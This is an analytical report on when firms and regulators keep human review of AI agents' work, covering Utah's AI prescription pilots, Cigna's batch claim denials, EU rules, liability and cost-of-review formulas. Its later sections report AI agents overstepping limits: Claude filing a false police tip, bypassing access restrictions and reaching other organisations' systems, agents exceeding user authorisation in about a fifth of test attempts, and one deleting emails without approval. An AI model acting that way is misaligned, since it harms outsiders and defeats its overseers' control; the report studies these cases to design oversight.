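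These criteria describe what people gave to Claude, but it is less clear what they left unreviewed. People have a reason to skip checking work when the stakes are low, but when work is easy to check, they can keep checking it with little effort. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, and some of them counted tasks that still needed light oversight as fully delegated.

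Some of the engineers used Claude mainly for unfamiliar work, because it saved them the most time there, while others used it for work they knew well, because they could tell when it was wrong. If two engineers at the insurer both delegate a database change and only one of them understands databases, their detection rates will differ greatly, even though the employer, product and task are the same.

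The survey took place when Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's best model, so the percentages are out of date, though the criteria may last longer. Many engineers said they had started with simple tasks and delegated harder ones as their trust grew, and they expected the boundary of what they delegate to keep moving.

### Will firms become more alike?

Someone who forecasts by task can reply that all these differences are temporary because firms are still experimenting. As firms gain experience, they will change unsuitable defaults, pay the one-off cost of rebuilding their processes, and copy rivals whose arrangements work better. The features of the task will then determine how much review it gets. AT&T's history fits this view, since every town eventually got automatic exchanges.

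There is some evidence of convergence in software. In the GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, human review of agents' changes became about as common as review of changes written by people. Those projects became more like ordinary software teams by reviewing more, so convergence doesn't imply that firms will settle on less review.

The reply is weakest about timing. A forecast for 2028 covers a time when many firms will still be in the middle of the change, and they may have to keep revising what they check if a better model arrives every few months. The reply works best for tasks where the right amount of review is obvious, since hardly any firm, whatever its history, will pay someone to check each meeting reminder.

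For tasks nearer the break-even point, firms can continue to differ in whether they review the work even if every firm calculates perfectly. In the earlier invoice example, an insurer whose clerks have to search for the documents should drop the review, while one whose software displays them side by side should keep it. If the first insurer bought the better software, both would have a clerk look at every invoice.

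## How law, licensing and liability set the amount of review

The law requires some reviews, and a firm can't drop those just because they cost more than they save. For example, American states normally let only licensed people prescribe drugs. Utah has begun to waive that rule for particular AI systems, and the terms of each waiver set how much of the system's work a physician checks.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

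In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

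The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title, reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each prescription renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so at least 90% would be unreviewed.

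Doctronic's proposal calls prescription refills "routine, guideline-based" work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill takes clinical judgement, because a physician has to reconsider the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused a day later, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

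The company and the board disagreed about whether the task is routine, but the state didn't have to decide who was right. Even a forecaster who knew the answer would have had to read the agreement to learn that physicians would check every renewal that spring and perhaps one in ten later.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure makes the system look better than it should, because only disputed renewals got a second review, and a second physician might have objected to some that the first had approved. Slides from the State of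 Utah give a fairer comparison, showing that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

A sample of 250 is also too small to reveal rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 included none. Utah has since tightened the rule and now requires 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase. This makes it harder for good results on one kind of drug to hide bad results on another.

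### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its system issues first prescriptions. An adult with mild or moderate acne uploads photographs and a medical history, and the system chooses from a list of approved topical treatments.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, physicians review a sample each week. Accounts differ on whether the 500 include the first 100. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, while Sunil's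 *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) describes it as the first 500 prescriptions.

The state's own description, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time, over hundreds of cases, and the system has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and later audit at least 10% each month. A poor system could therefore stay under full review for the whole pilot, whereas a rule based only on the number of patients would reduce review as soon as enough people signed up.

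In the second stage, a physician who spots a mistake within a day or a week can usually tell the patient to stop using the cream, so these prescriptions still count as reviewed. In the third stage, most of these prescriptions will no longer count as reviewed.

The 2003 grid lists medical diagnosis as non-routine work, which implies that physicians would keep doing this task with help from computers. Utah's regulators instead considered how much harm a wrong answer could do and how hard it would be to undo. Acne creams are low risk by that test. The features of a task still matter when a regulator sets the amount of review, but the regulator can count all the harm to patients.

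If a patient is severely injured, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians check everything. Federal law may add requirements that a state can't waive. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### A doctor's signature without a doctor's review

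Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even in the later phases, when that physician may never have seen the case. Doctronic's agreement protects physicians from state discipline if their only part in a renewal was "being the named prescriber". Utah publishes these terms, so anyone can find out that the named physician may not have reviewed the case, but patients of the American health insurer Cigna had no such warning about the physicians named in their cases.

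Many states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna handled this requirement. A program called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, it went to one of the company's doctors, who signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

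Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have spent 25,000 hours.

In one case, a Cigna doctor refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

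Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no one was refused care.

PxDx isn't an AI agent, and comparing a code with a list is a routine task. The routine task framework would have correctly predicted that a machine would do it. It would not have explained why a doctor signed the result, which was for legal reasons, or why the doctor did so little checking before signing.

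Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that a properly reviewed refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the claims were worth, so the company had been paying small claims. The legal duty to review had indirectly protected patients by making small refusals unprofitable. That protection disappeared once a review took a second. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

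The review inequality assumes that errors hurt the firm, but an insurer can profit from wrongly refusing a claim. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if every appeal succeeded, wrongly refusing a $350 claim would save the company $332.50 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. With careful review, Cigna would have had to pay for the doctor's time and would have lost most of that saving.

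Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the claim that Cigna had broken the terms of its plans by leaving medical decisions to an algorithm (MLex, *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI to deny treatments*, 2025). The judge did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied violating federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

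### What California requires now

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions and consider the patient's medical history and the recommendation of whoever requested the care. The law doesn't require a person to approve a request before the insurer grants it.

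California's health insurers are therefore likely to let software approve many requests without human review but have a clinician decide every refusal, even if the software becomes more accurate than the clinicians.

It is harder to predict whether the clinician will read the file. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when Cigna was using PxDx, and a former Cigna official said the company's lawyers had approved the idea. SB 1120 makes signing in batches much harder to defend, because it lists what the reviewer has to consider. But it doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A doctor could glance at each file for 20 seconds and agree with the software every time. State inspectors could detect this only from the insurer's own records of how its reviewers work.

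### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made "solely" by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right doesn't apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data.

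Suppose the imaginary insurer operates in the EU and can show that automated decisions are necessary for its contracts. It may then refuse claims automatically, as long as customers can ask for a person to review the decision. If they ask as rarely as Cigna expected its patients to appeal, no person will review 95% of the refusals. German law adds an exception for insurers that grant the customer's request, so in Germany too, an insurer can pay claims automatically more easily than it can refuse them.

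A firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding token human review. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A reviewer who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds would not meet that standard. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court also held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

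Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

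For most high-risk systems, the Act requires that someone be able to intervene, but it does not require anyone to check each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An insurer could therefore comply with Article 14 without reviewing most outputs.

The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not include matching invoices or fixing an ordinary app. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendment also moved the date for AI built into certain regulated products to August 2, 2028. A forecast about European hiring software could therefore be right for mid-2027 and wrong for mid-2028,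 even if the software and the task stay the same.

### Making firms pay for their agents' mistakes

Liability lets the firm decide how to prevent errors but makes it pay for those that occur. In the review inequality, this raises s, the share of the loss that the firm bears.

In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website and, as the British Columbia tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that customers don't have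 to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Suppose 1% of an airline chatbot's answers about refunds are wrong, each error costs a customer $650, and a reviewer would catch 80% of the errors. If the airline had to compensate every misled customer, review would save it $5.20 per answer, so a $2 check would be worth it. If only one misled customer in twenty claims, the airline bears 5% of the loss (s = 0.05) and review saves it 26 cents per answer. A ruling like *Moffatt* therefore changes what a firm does only if enough customers notice the error and think $650 is worth a dispute.

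A small-claims tribunal decided the case, so it also has limited legal force and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent that cancelled the ticket by itself could do more harm and leave more room for dispute about who had authorised the cancellation.

Lawmakers and courts have begun to close off some of the ways companies can avoid liability for what their AI does. California now bars companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*). In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a software company could face discrimination claims as the legal agent of employers that used its tools to screen applicants. If such claims succeed, the developer will be liable for part of the harm, and it can change the product's default settings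 for every customer.

Contracts may not cover this division of responsibility. Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, describes an exercise in which executives handled a simulated crisis at a fictional company. The vendors' contracts didn't specify who was responsible for an agent's mistake, and the records weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done. A firm in that position can't estimate s, so it can't calculate whether review is worthwhile.

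Liability also depends on someone discovering the error. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. Half took 70 days or more to discover, and security controls detected only 11. Most of the incidents were not everyday mistakes like a wrong refund, which may be even less likely to be discovered.

Utah relaxes the licensing rule but keeps liability in place. Its agreements preserve patients' right to sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy prohibits companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims. The company still has a financial reason to prevent errors when physicians stop checking most prescriptions, though it may decide that better software is cheaper than physician review.

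### Insurance for agents' errors

Liability insurance can weaken that reason. Suppose the imaginary insurer bears 30% of the harm from wrongly refused claims. With the earlier figures, each $100 review saves it $180. If it buys a policy from another company that covers 80% of its losses, the review saves it only $36, less than its cost, so the insurer has a reason to drop it. The insurer again has a reason to review if the policy requires it or charges enough extra for unreviewed refusals.

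Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of business liability policy. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion again bears the AI losses it excludes, so the firm's s goes back up.

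Other companies sell specialised cover. In 2025 Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The firm would still bear the losses from the original 5% of errors, so most of the usual reasons for human review remain.

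Underwriters could eventually do much of what regulators do now by basing premiums on how a firm checks its agents. They would need data on losses to do this, but little exists for agents, and the models change often enough to make old data unreliable. Until underwriters have better data, their decision to exclude a task from coverage may be better evidence of what they don't know than of how dangerous the task is.

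### Does a duty to review protect people?

The case for mandatory review is strongest when the person harmed neither chose the agent nor pays for the check. In the earlier example of refused claims, the insurer skips a $100 review that would prevent $600 of harm on average. Liability won't fix this if few customers appeal, and those who are ill or short of money may be the least able to. A duty to review protects customers even if they don't appeal.

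That benefit depends on how many wrong refusals reviewers catch. The $600 estimate is based on them catching 60%. If they caught only 10%, the review would prevent $100 of harm and barely cover its cost. If they clicked through refusals, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, the review would prevent almost no harm, though it would also cost very little.

A signature without a review can also leave people worse off than having no reviewer. A patient who gets a refusal signed by a doctor will probably assume the doctor considered the case, and may not appeal. Regulators can be misled too. Utah declined to suspend Doctronic's pilot because a physician reviewed every refill. That is a good reason only if those physicians would notice a bad refill, and reviewers who agree with a system 91% of the time could easily get into the habit of agreeing.

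Review can harm the people it is meant to protect if it delays what they need. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an approval may be in more danger than one whose renewal nobody checked. Doctronic has an obvious interest in this argument, but the harm from delay is real, and a rule based only on the agent's errors will not account for it.

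Licensing is an alternative to checking each output. Physicians write most prescriptions without another physician's approval because they have already completed years of training and passed examinations. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, said that through the renewal pilot Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". Bressman and other experts are not necessarily against this, but they want AI systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

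If states licensed AI systems the way they license doctors, the systems could lawfully issue most prescriptions without review. But a fault in a widely used system can affect everyone who uses it on the same day, which is many more people than one doctor's bad habit affects. A licensed system would need new tests whenever it changed, and audits of a sample of its prescriptions between tests.

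## Where oversight should concentrate

Many firms will probably stop reviewing matched invoices, and people outside those firms have little reason to mind. But when a firm wrongly refuses a claim, the customer loses the money. To decide where to restore review, a regulator therefore has to consider both where it will be missing and the losses that the firm ignores.

### Review that is worth having but that a firm won't pay for

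A firm keeps review if p·d·s·H > r, which counts only its own share s of the harm. If we count everyone's losses, s drops out, and review is worth having if p·d·H > r. Dividing both conditions by p·d makes them easier to compare:

- The firm will review if s·H > r/(p·d).
- Review is worth having if H > r/(p·d).

The quantity r/(p·d) is the cost of catching one error. For example, a $100 review finds an error in 3% of the insurer's refusals, so each error caught costs $3,333. Review is worth having but missing when

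s·H < r/(p·d) < H

Oversight should concentrate on tasks where catching an error costs less than the harm it does, but more than the firm's share of that harm.

| Task | Firm's loss per error, s·H | Cost of catching one error, r/(p·d) | Total harm per error, H | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice | $50 | $250 | $50 | No review, and none needed |
| Making a tested software change | $500 | $1,200 | $500 | No review, and none needed |
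| Refusing a claim | $2,000 | $3,333 | $20,000 | Review is worth having but missing |
| Changing software that has access to a live customer database | $90,000 | $1,200 | $100,000 | The firm reviews unprompted |

The last task, which is new, has the same error rate, detection rate and review cost as the tested software change, but a mistake could corrupt thousands of customers' records. The insurer bears 90% of that harm, because it has to restore the data and compensate the customers. A $30 review saves the insurer $2,250 on average, so it would review the work even if no rule required it. Outside oversight would therefore add most on a different task, even though this one has the highest stakes.

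A regulator could get the insurer to review refusals by making it bear more than a sixth of the harm. Cheaper review would have the same effect. The review saves the insurer $60, so the insurer would review refusals without any legal duty if better software cut the cost to $50 by putting the policy, the photographs and the plumber's report on one screen.

### Volume, lasting damage and late discovery

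Volume affects which task a regulator should look at first. Each unreviewed refusal causes a net loss of $500, because a $100 review would have prevented $600 of harm. An insurer that refuses 5,000 claims a year without review causes a net loss of $2.5 million, while one that refuses 50 causes one of $25,000, which may not justify an inspector's time. Volume doesn't change whether each review is worthwhile, because ten times as many refusals need ten times as many reviews.

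Irreversibility affects when a person has to look. If k is the share of the harm that nobody can undo by the time of the review, then the review saves

p · d · (1 − k) · H

An insurer can still pay a wrongly refused customer a week later, so k might be 10%, and a late review would save $540. If an agent has permanently deleted customer records, k is 100%, and even a perfect review afterwards saves nothing.

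The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more errors it produces. Suppose an update makes the insurer's agent misread a clause about frozen pipes, so that it wrongly refuses one extra claim a day. An audit that finds the fault after a week limits the damage to seven refusals, or $140,000. If the fault goes unnoticed for 70 days, the damage is $1.4 million. Half of the agent incidents in the public record that Vogel cites took at least 70 days to discover.

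Errors that many firms share are particularly hard to discover. Suppose 200 insurers use the same model, each refuses 2,000 claims a year, and a fault in the model causes one wrong refusal in every thousand. Each insurer wrongly refuses two customers a year, which adds up to 400 customers across all the insurers, at a cost of $8 million. If 5% of those customers complain, there are 20 complaints. About nine in ten insurers receive none, and nearly all the others receive one, which looks like an isolated mistake. Only someone who saw all 20 complaints together could recognise the pattern.

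### Three rules for choosing where to look

A regulator with few inspectors has to rank tasks. It could start with the least routine ones, on the theory that these need people most. It could start with those that cost the most to verify, since firms are likely to drop those reviews first. Or it could start with those that have the highest expected harm to others, p·(1−s)·H, the average loss to people outside the firm from one unreviewed output.

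| Task | Rank by routine score (least routine first) | Rank by cost to verify | Rank by expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a claim | 3 | 1 ($100) | 1 ($900) |
| Changing software with access to the live database | 1, tied | 2, tied ($30) | 2 ($500) |
| Making a tested software change | 1, tied | 2, tied ($30) | 3, tied ($0) |
| Matching an invoice | 4 | 4 ($2) | 3, tied ($0) |

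The routine score does worst. Following it would send the first inspectors to the software team, although the insurer already reviews the dangerous changes and the others aren't worth reviewing. A change that could lose customers' records also gets the same score as one that could only inconvenience the insurer, because both involve the same kind of work. Refusals rank third under this score because they combine rule-following with judgement.

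Ranking tasks by the cost of verifying them puts refusals first, but partly by luck, because the ranking ignores who bears the loss from a mistake. If an agent drafted the lease for the insurer's own offices and a lawyer charged $500 to check it, the lease would top the list, even though the insurer would bear nearly all the loss itself. The ranking can also put a task too low because it is cheap to check. Suppose the insurer's agent emails medical reports to customers, one in a thousand goes to the wrong person, and each such mistake does $10,000 of harm, of which the insurer bears a tenth. A $2 check that catches 90% of these mistakes prevents $9 of harm per email but saves the insurer only 90 cents. The insurer will therefore skip a check worth doing, yet the task would rank level with invoices.

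Ranking by expected harm to others is the best of the three rules because it handles both of these cases correctly. But it puts the live database second, even though the insurer reviews those changes anyway. A regulator should therefore use this ranking to make a shortlist, then remove the tasks that firms have their own reasons to review.

A further possibility is to allocate oversight by how competent the agent is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a "minimum sufficient oversight principle", under which a firm should spend as little on oversight as it can while still meeting a quality target. If σ is the share of outputs that the agent gets right before anyone corrects them, the amount of each kind of work that it should do under review is proportional to

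σ · √(σ(1 − σ))

This is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. Reviewing a much weaker agent mostly means redoing its work, while reviewing a much stronger one turns up few errors. The formula gives 0.10 for invoices, where σ is 0.99, and 0.21 for the other three tasks, where σ is 0.95.

The formula counts outputs only as right or wrong, so it treats a change that could do $500 of harm exactly like one that could do $100,000. It could help a firm divide its reviewers among tasks with similar stakes, but not help a regulator decide which tasks matter. Azevedo has also tested the theory mainly on simulations built from the same assumptions.

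### A randomised trial of concentrated review

The best evidence that concentrating human effort can work comes from breast cancer screening. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. A randomised trial compared this with a system in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

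The trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For about half of them, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. This cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in an earlier analysis of the same trial.

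The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The ASCO Post reports 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the trial was designed to test whether the new system was meaningfully worse, and found that it wasn't. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with no increase in false alarms. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) adds that this improvement appeared for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

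Radiologists in the trial did much less reading and the results were at least as good, as advocates of concentrating oversight would hope. However, the AI both decided who read each scan and supported the radiologists while they read, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from directing their attention.

The comparison with office work is limited in other ways too. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the study supports using one reader instead of two on low-risk scans, but not removing human readers altogether. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that it "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI". A missed cancer also usually becomes apparent eventually, so a screening programme can find out whether its score directed radiologists to the right scans, whereas an insurer may never learn which of its refusals were wrong. Finally, the score ranks scans by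 the probability of cancer, which is reasonable when a missed cancer is terrible for any patient. An insurer's errors range from a $50 overpayment to the loss of its customers' records, so a score based only on probability would be a poor guide to which cases need review.

Risk scores can also miss the cases that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied two versions of a screening model to past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%, so more than half of them would have had a single reader under the Swedish rule. An insurer that develops a risk score from the errors its reviewers have caught could have the same problem, so it should also have people check a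 random sample of low-scoring outputs.

England has begun a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Harm to outsiders from work that looked safe

Ranking tasks by harm to others only works if someone can foresee the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company apparently did not foresee it. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found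 had minimal real-world impact.

In the best-known case, a task that sounds harmless led to a false police tip. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to say that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

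Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to anyone. They called the delay "unacceptable".

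Filling in a web form is ordinary clerical work, and a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that no one would review it. But the potential harm depended on who would receive the form. A spam filter, rather than human oversight, kept the tip from reaching a detective. If the tip had got through, the police would have wasted time on it, and the victim's family might have had false hopes. Anthropic would have suffered little unless someone traced the tip back to it.

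An earlier investigation shows how hard it can be to find such cases even with good records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, more serious than the October ones, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

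Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity. Having people review them at $2 each would have cost over $18 million. Searching by machine is the only practical way to cover so many records, but the fourth case was found because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to outsiders.

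All of these cases come from tests and internal use, so they don't show how often agents misbehave when customers use them. Anthropic also kept detailed logs, searched them and published the results. A firm that does none of this will report fewer incidents, even if its agents misbehave just as often.

### When agents exceed their authority

If agents were more careful when the stakes are high, high-stakes tasks would need less oversight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For example, an agent might have permission to look up a software error on a forum but not to post there from the user's account, though the environment let it do both. They ran four models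 in three kinds of agent software, each at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 attempts.

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of attempts, with rates for individual set-ups ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. Comparisons between tasks are more useful than these rates, which don't estimate how often agents exceed their authority at work because the researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong.

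In 91 pairs of similar tasks, the agents overstepped in 17.9% of attempts when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. The agents were at best slightly more careful when more was at stake, so a firm shouldn't rely on an agent to recognise which of its actions need a person's approval.

Reviewers need a record of what the agent did as well as the result, because checking the finished work wouldn't reliably reveal unauthorised actions. Among attempts that completed the task, 19.1% included one. An engineer who sees that a software error is gone may never learn that the agent posted confidential code on a public forum to fix it.

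Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the attempts in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others. Zhang and colleagues found a similar link after adjusting for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task. However, the agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked in attempts where they were already being more cautious, and asking may not have caused the better behaviour. Busy people will also leave some questions unanswered and approve some unauthorised actions, which the simulated user never did.

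An instruction to ask first can also fail. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing without approval. The agent began deleting emails anyway, apparently because it had lost the instruction while condensing a large inbox to fit its working memory. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. If the email software had blocked deletions until Yue approved them, the agent could not have deleted the emails even after losing the instruction.

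### Matching the tool to the task

A gate blocks one kind of action until a person approves it and lets the agent do everything else freely. Gates suit harmful actions that nobody can undo. They can take little of reviewers' time, because few actions need approval. If an agent takes 200 steps to process a claim and only the last is a payment, a gate on payments requires one approval instead of 200. People are also less likely to approve requests out of habit when they seldom see them.

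The firm should decide where to put gates by comparing the burden of approval with the potential harm to everyone affected. Irreversibility alone isn't a good reason for a gate, because a meeting reminder can't be unsent but does little harm. The insurer should therefore require approval for commands that change live customer records and for anything the agent sends to an outside organisation's website. Requiring approval for website submissions would have given someone a chance to stop the false police tip, which the instructions didn't forbid.

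Sampled audits suit frequent outputs that someone can still correct. If a fault affects 1% of refusals, an audit of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty refusal. If the auditors recognise only 60% of the errors they see, the chance of finding the fault falls to 84%. At $100 per refusal, the audit costs $30,000. Reviewing all 5,000 refusals would cost $500,000 but prevent $3 million of harm. The audit can match that benefit only if the insurer uses it to fix the cause and corrects the wrong refusals it has already made. Someone other than the insurer should choose the sample, because the insurer profits from wrong refusals that nobody finds.

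Even a good audit at one firm is unlikely to catch a rare error that many firms share. In the example of the 200 insurers, an audit of 300 refusals would have about a one in four chance of including one caused by the shared fault. If the insurers had to report confirmed errors to one body, that body could compare the 20 complaints and find the pattern. But incident reports depend on somebody noticing the error, so they work better when customers are refused than when people receive a convincing but false answer.

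A deployment register lists which firms use which models for which decisions. When one insurer reports a fault, the regulator can see which others to warn, though the register doesn't catch errors by itself. The entries need to include the agent software as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its authority in about 14% of attempts in two kinds of agent software and 19% in a third. The register should cover only decisions that can seriously harm people outside the firm, because one that included every agent that sends meeting reminders would be expensive to maintain and hard to use.

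These tools work best in combination. The insurer could have a person review each refusal within a few days, while an outside auditor checks a sample to see whether the reviewers are reading them. For invoices, the insurer's own small audit is enough, and a regulator has no reason to be involved.

### What a regulator can't observe

One objection is that a regulator can't see the quantities that determine whether a task will run without review. The firm may not have measured them, and if it did, it has a reason to report flattering figures.

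Existing review can make the problem worse because the quality of the corrected work hides the quality of the agent, which Azevedo calls "masking". Suppose the insurer does review its refusals. The agent gets 95% right and the reviewers catch 60% of the rest, so 98% of the final decisions are right. If the insurer uses the 98% to justify ending review, the share of wrong refusals will rise from 2% to 5%. A regulator should therefore ask for the agent's decisions from before anyone corrected them. Utah's prescription pilots do this, in effect, by measuring how often physicians agree with the system's recommendations.

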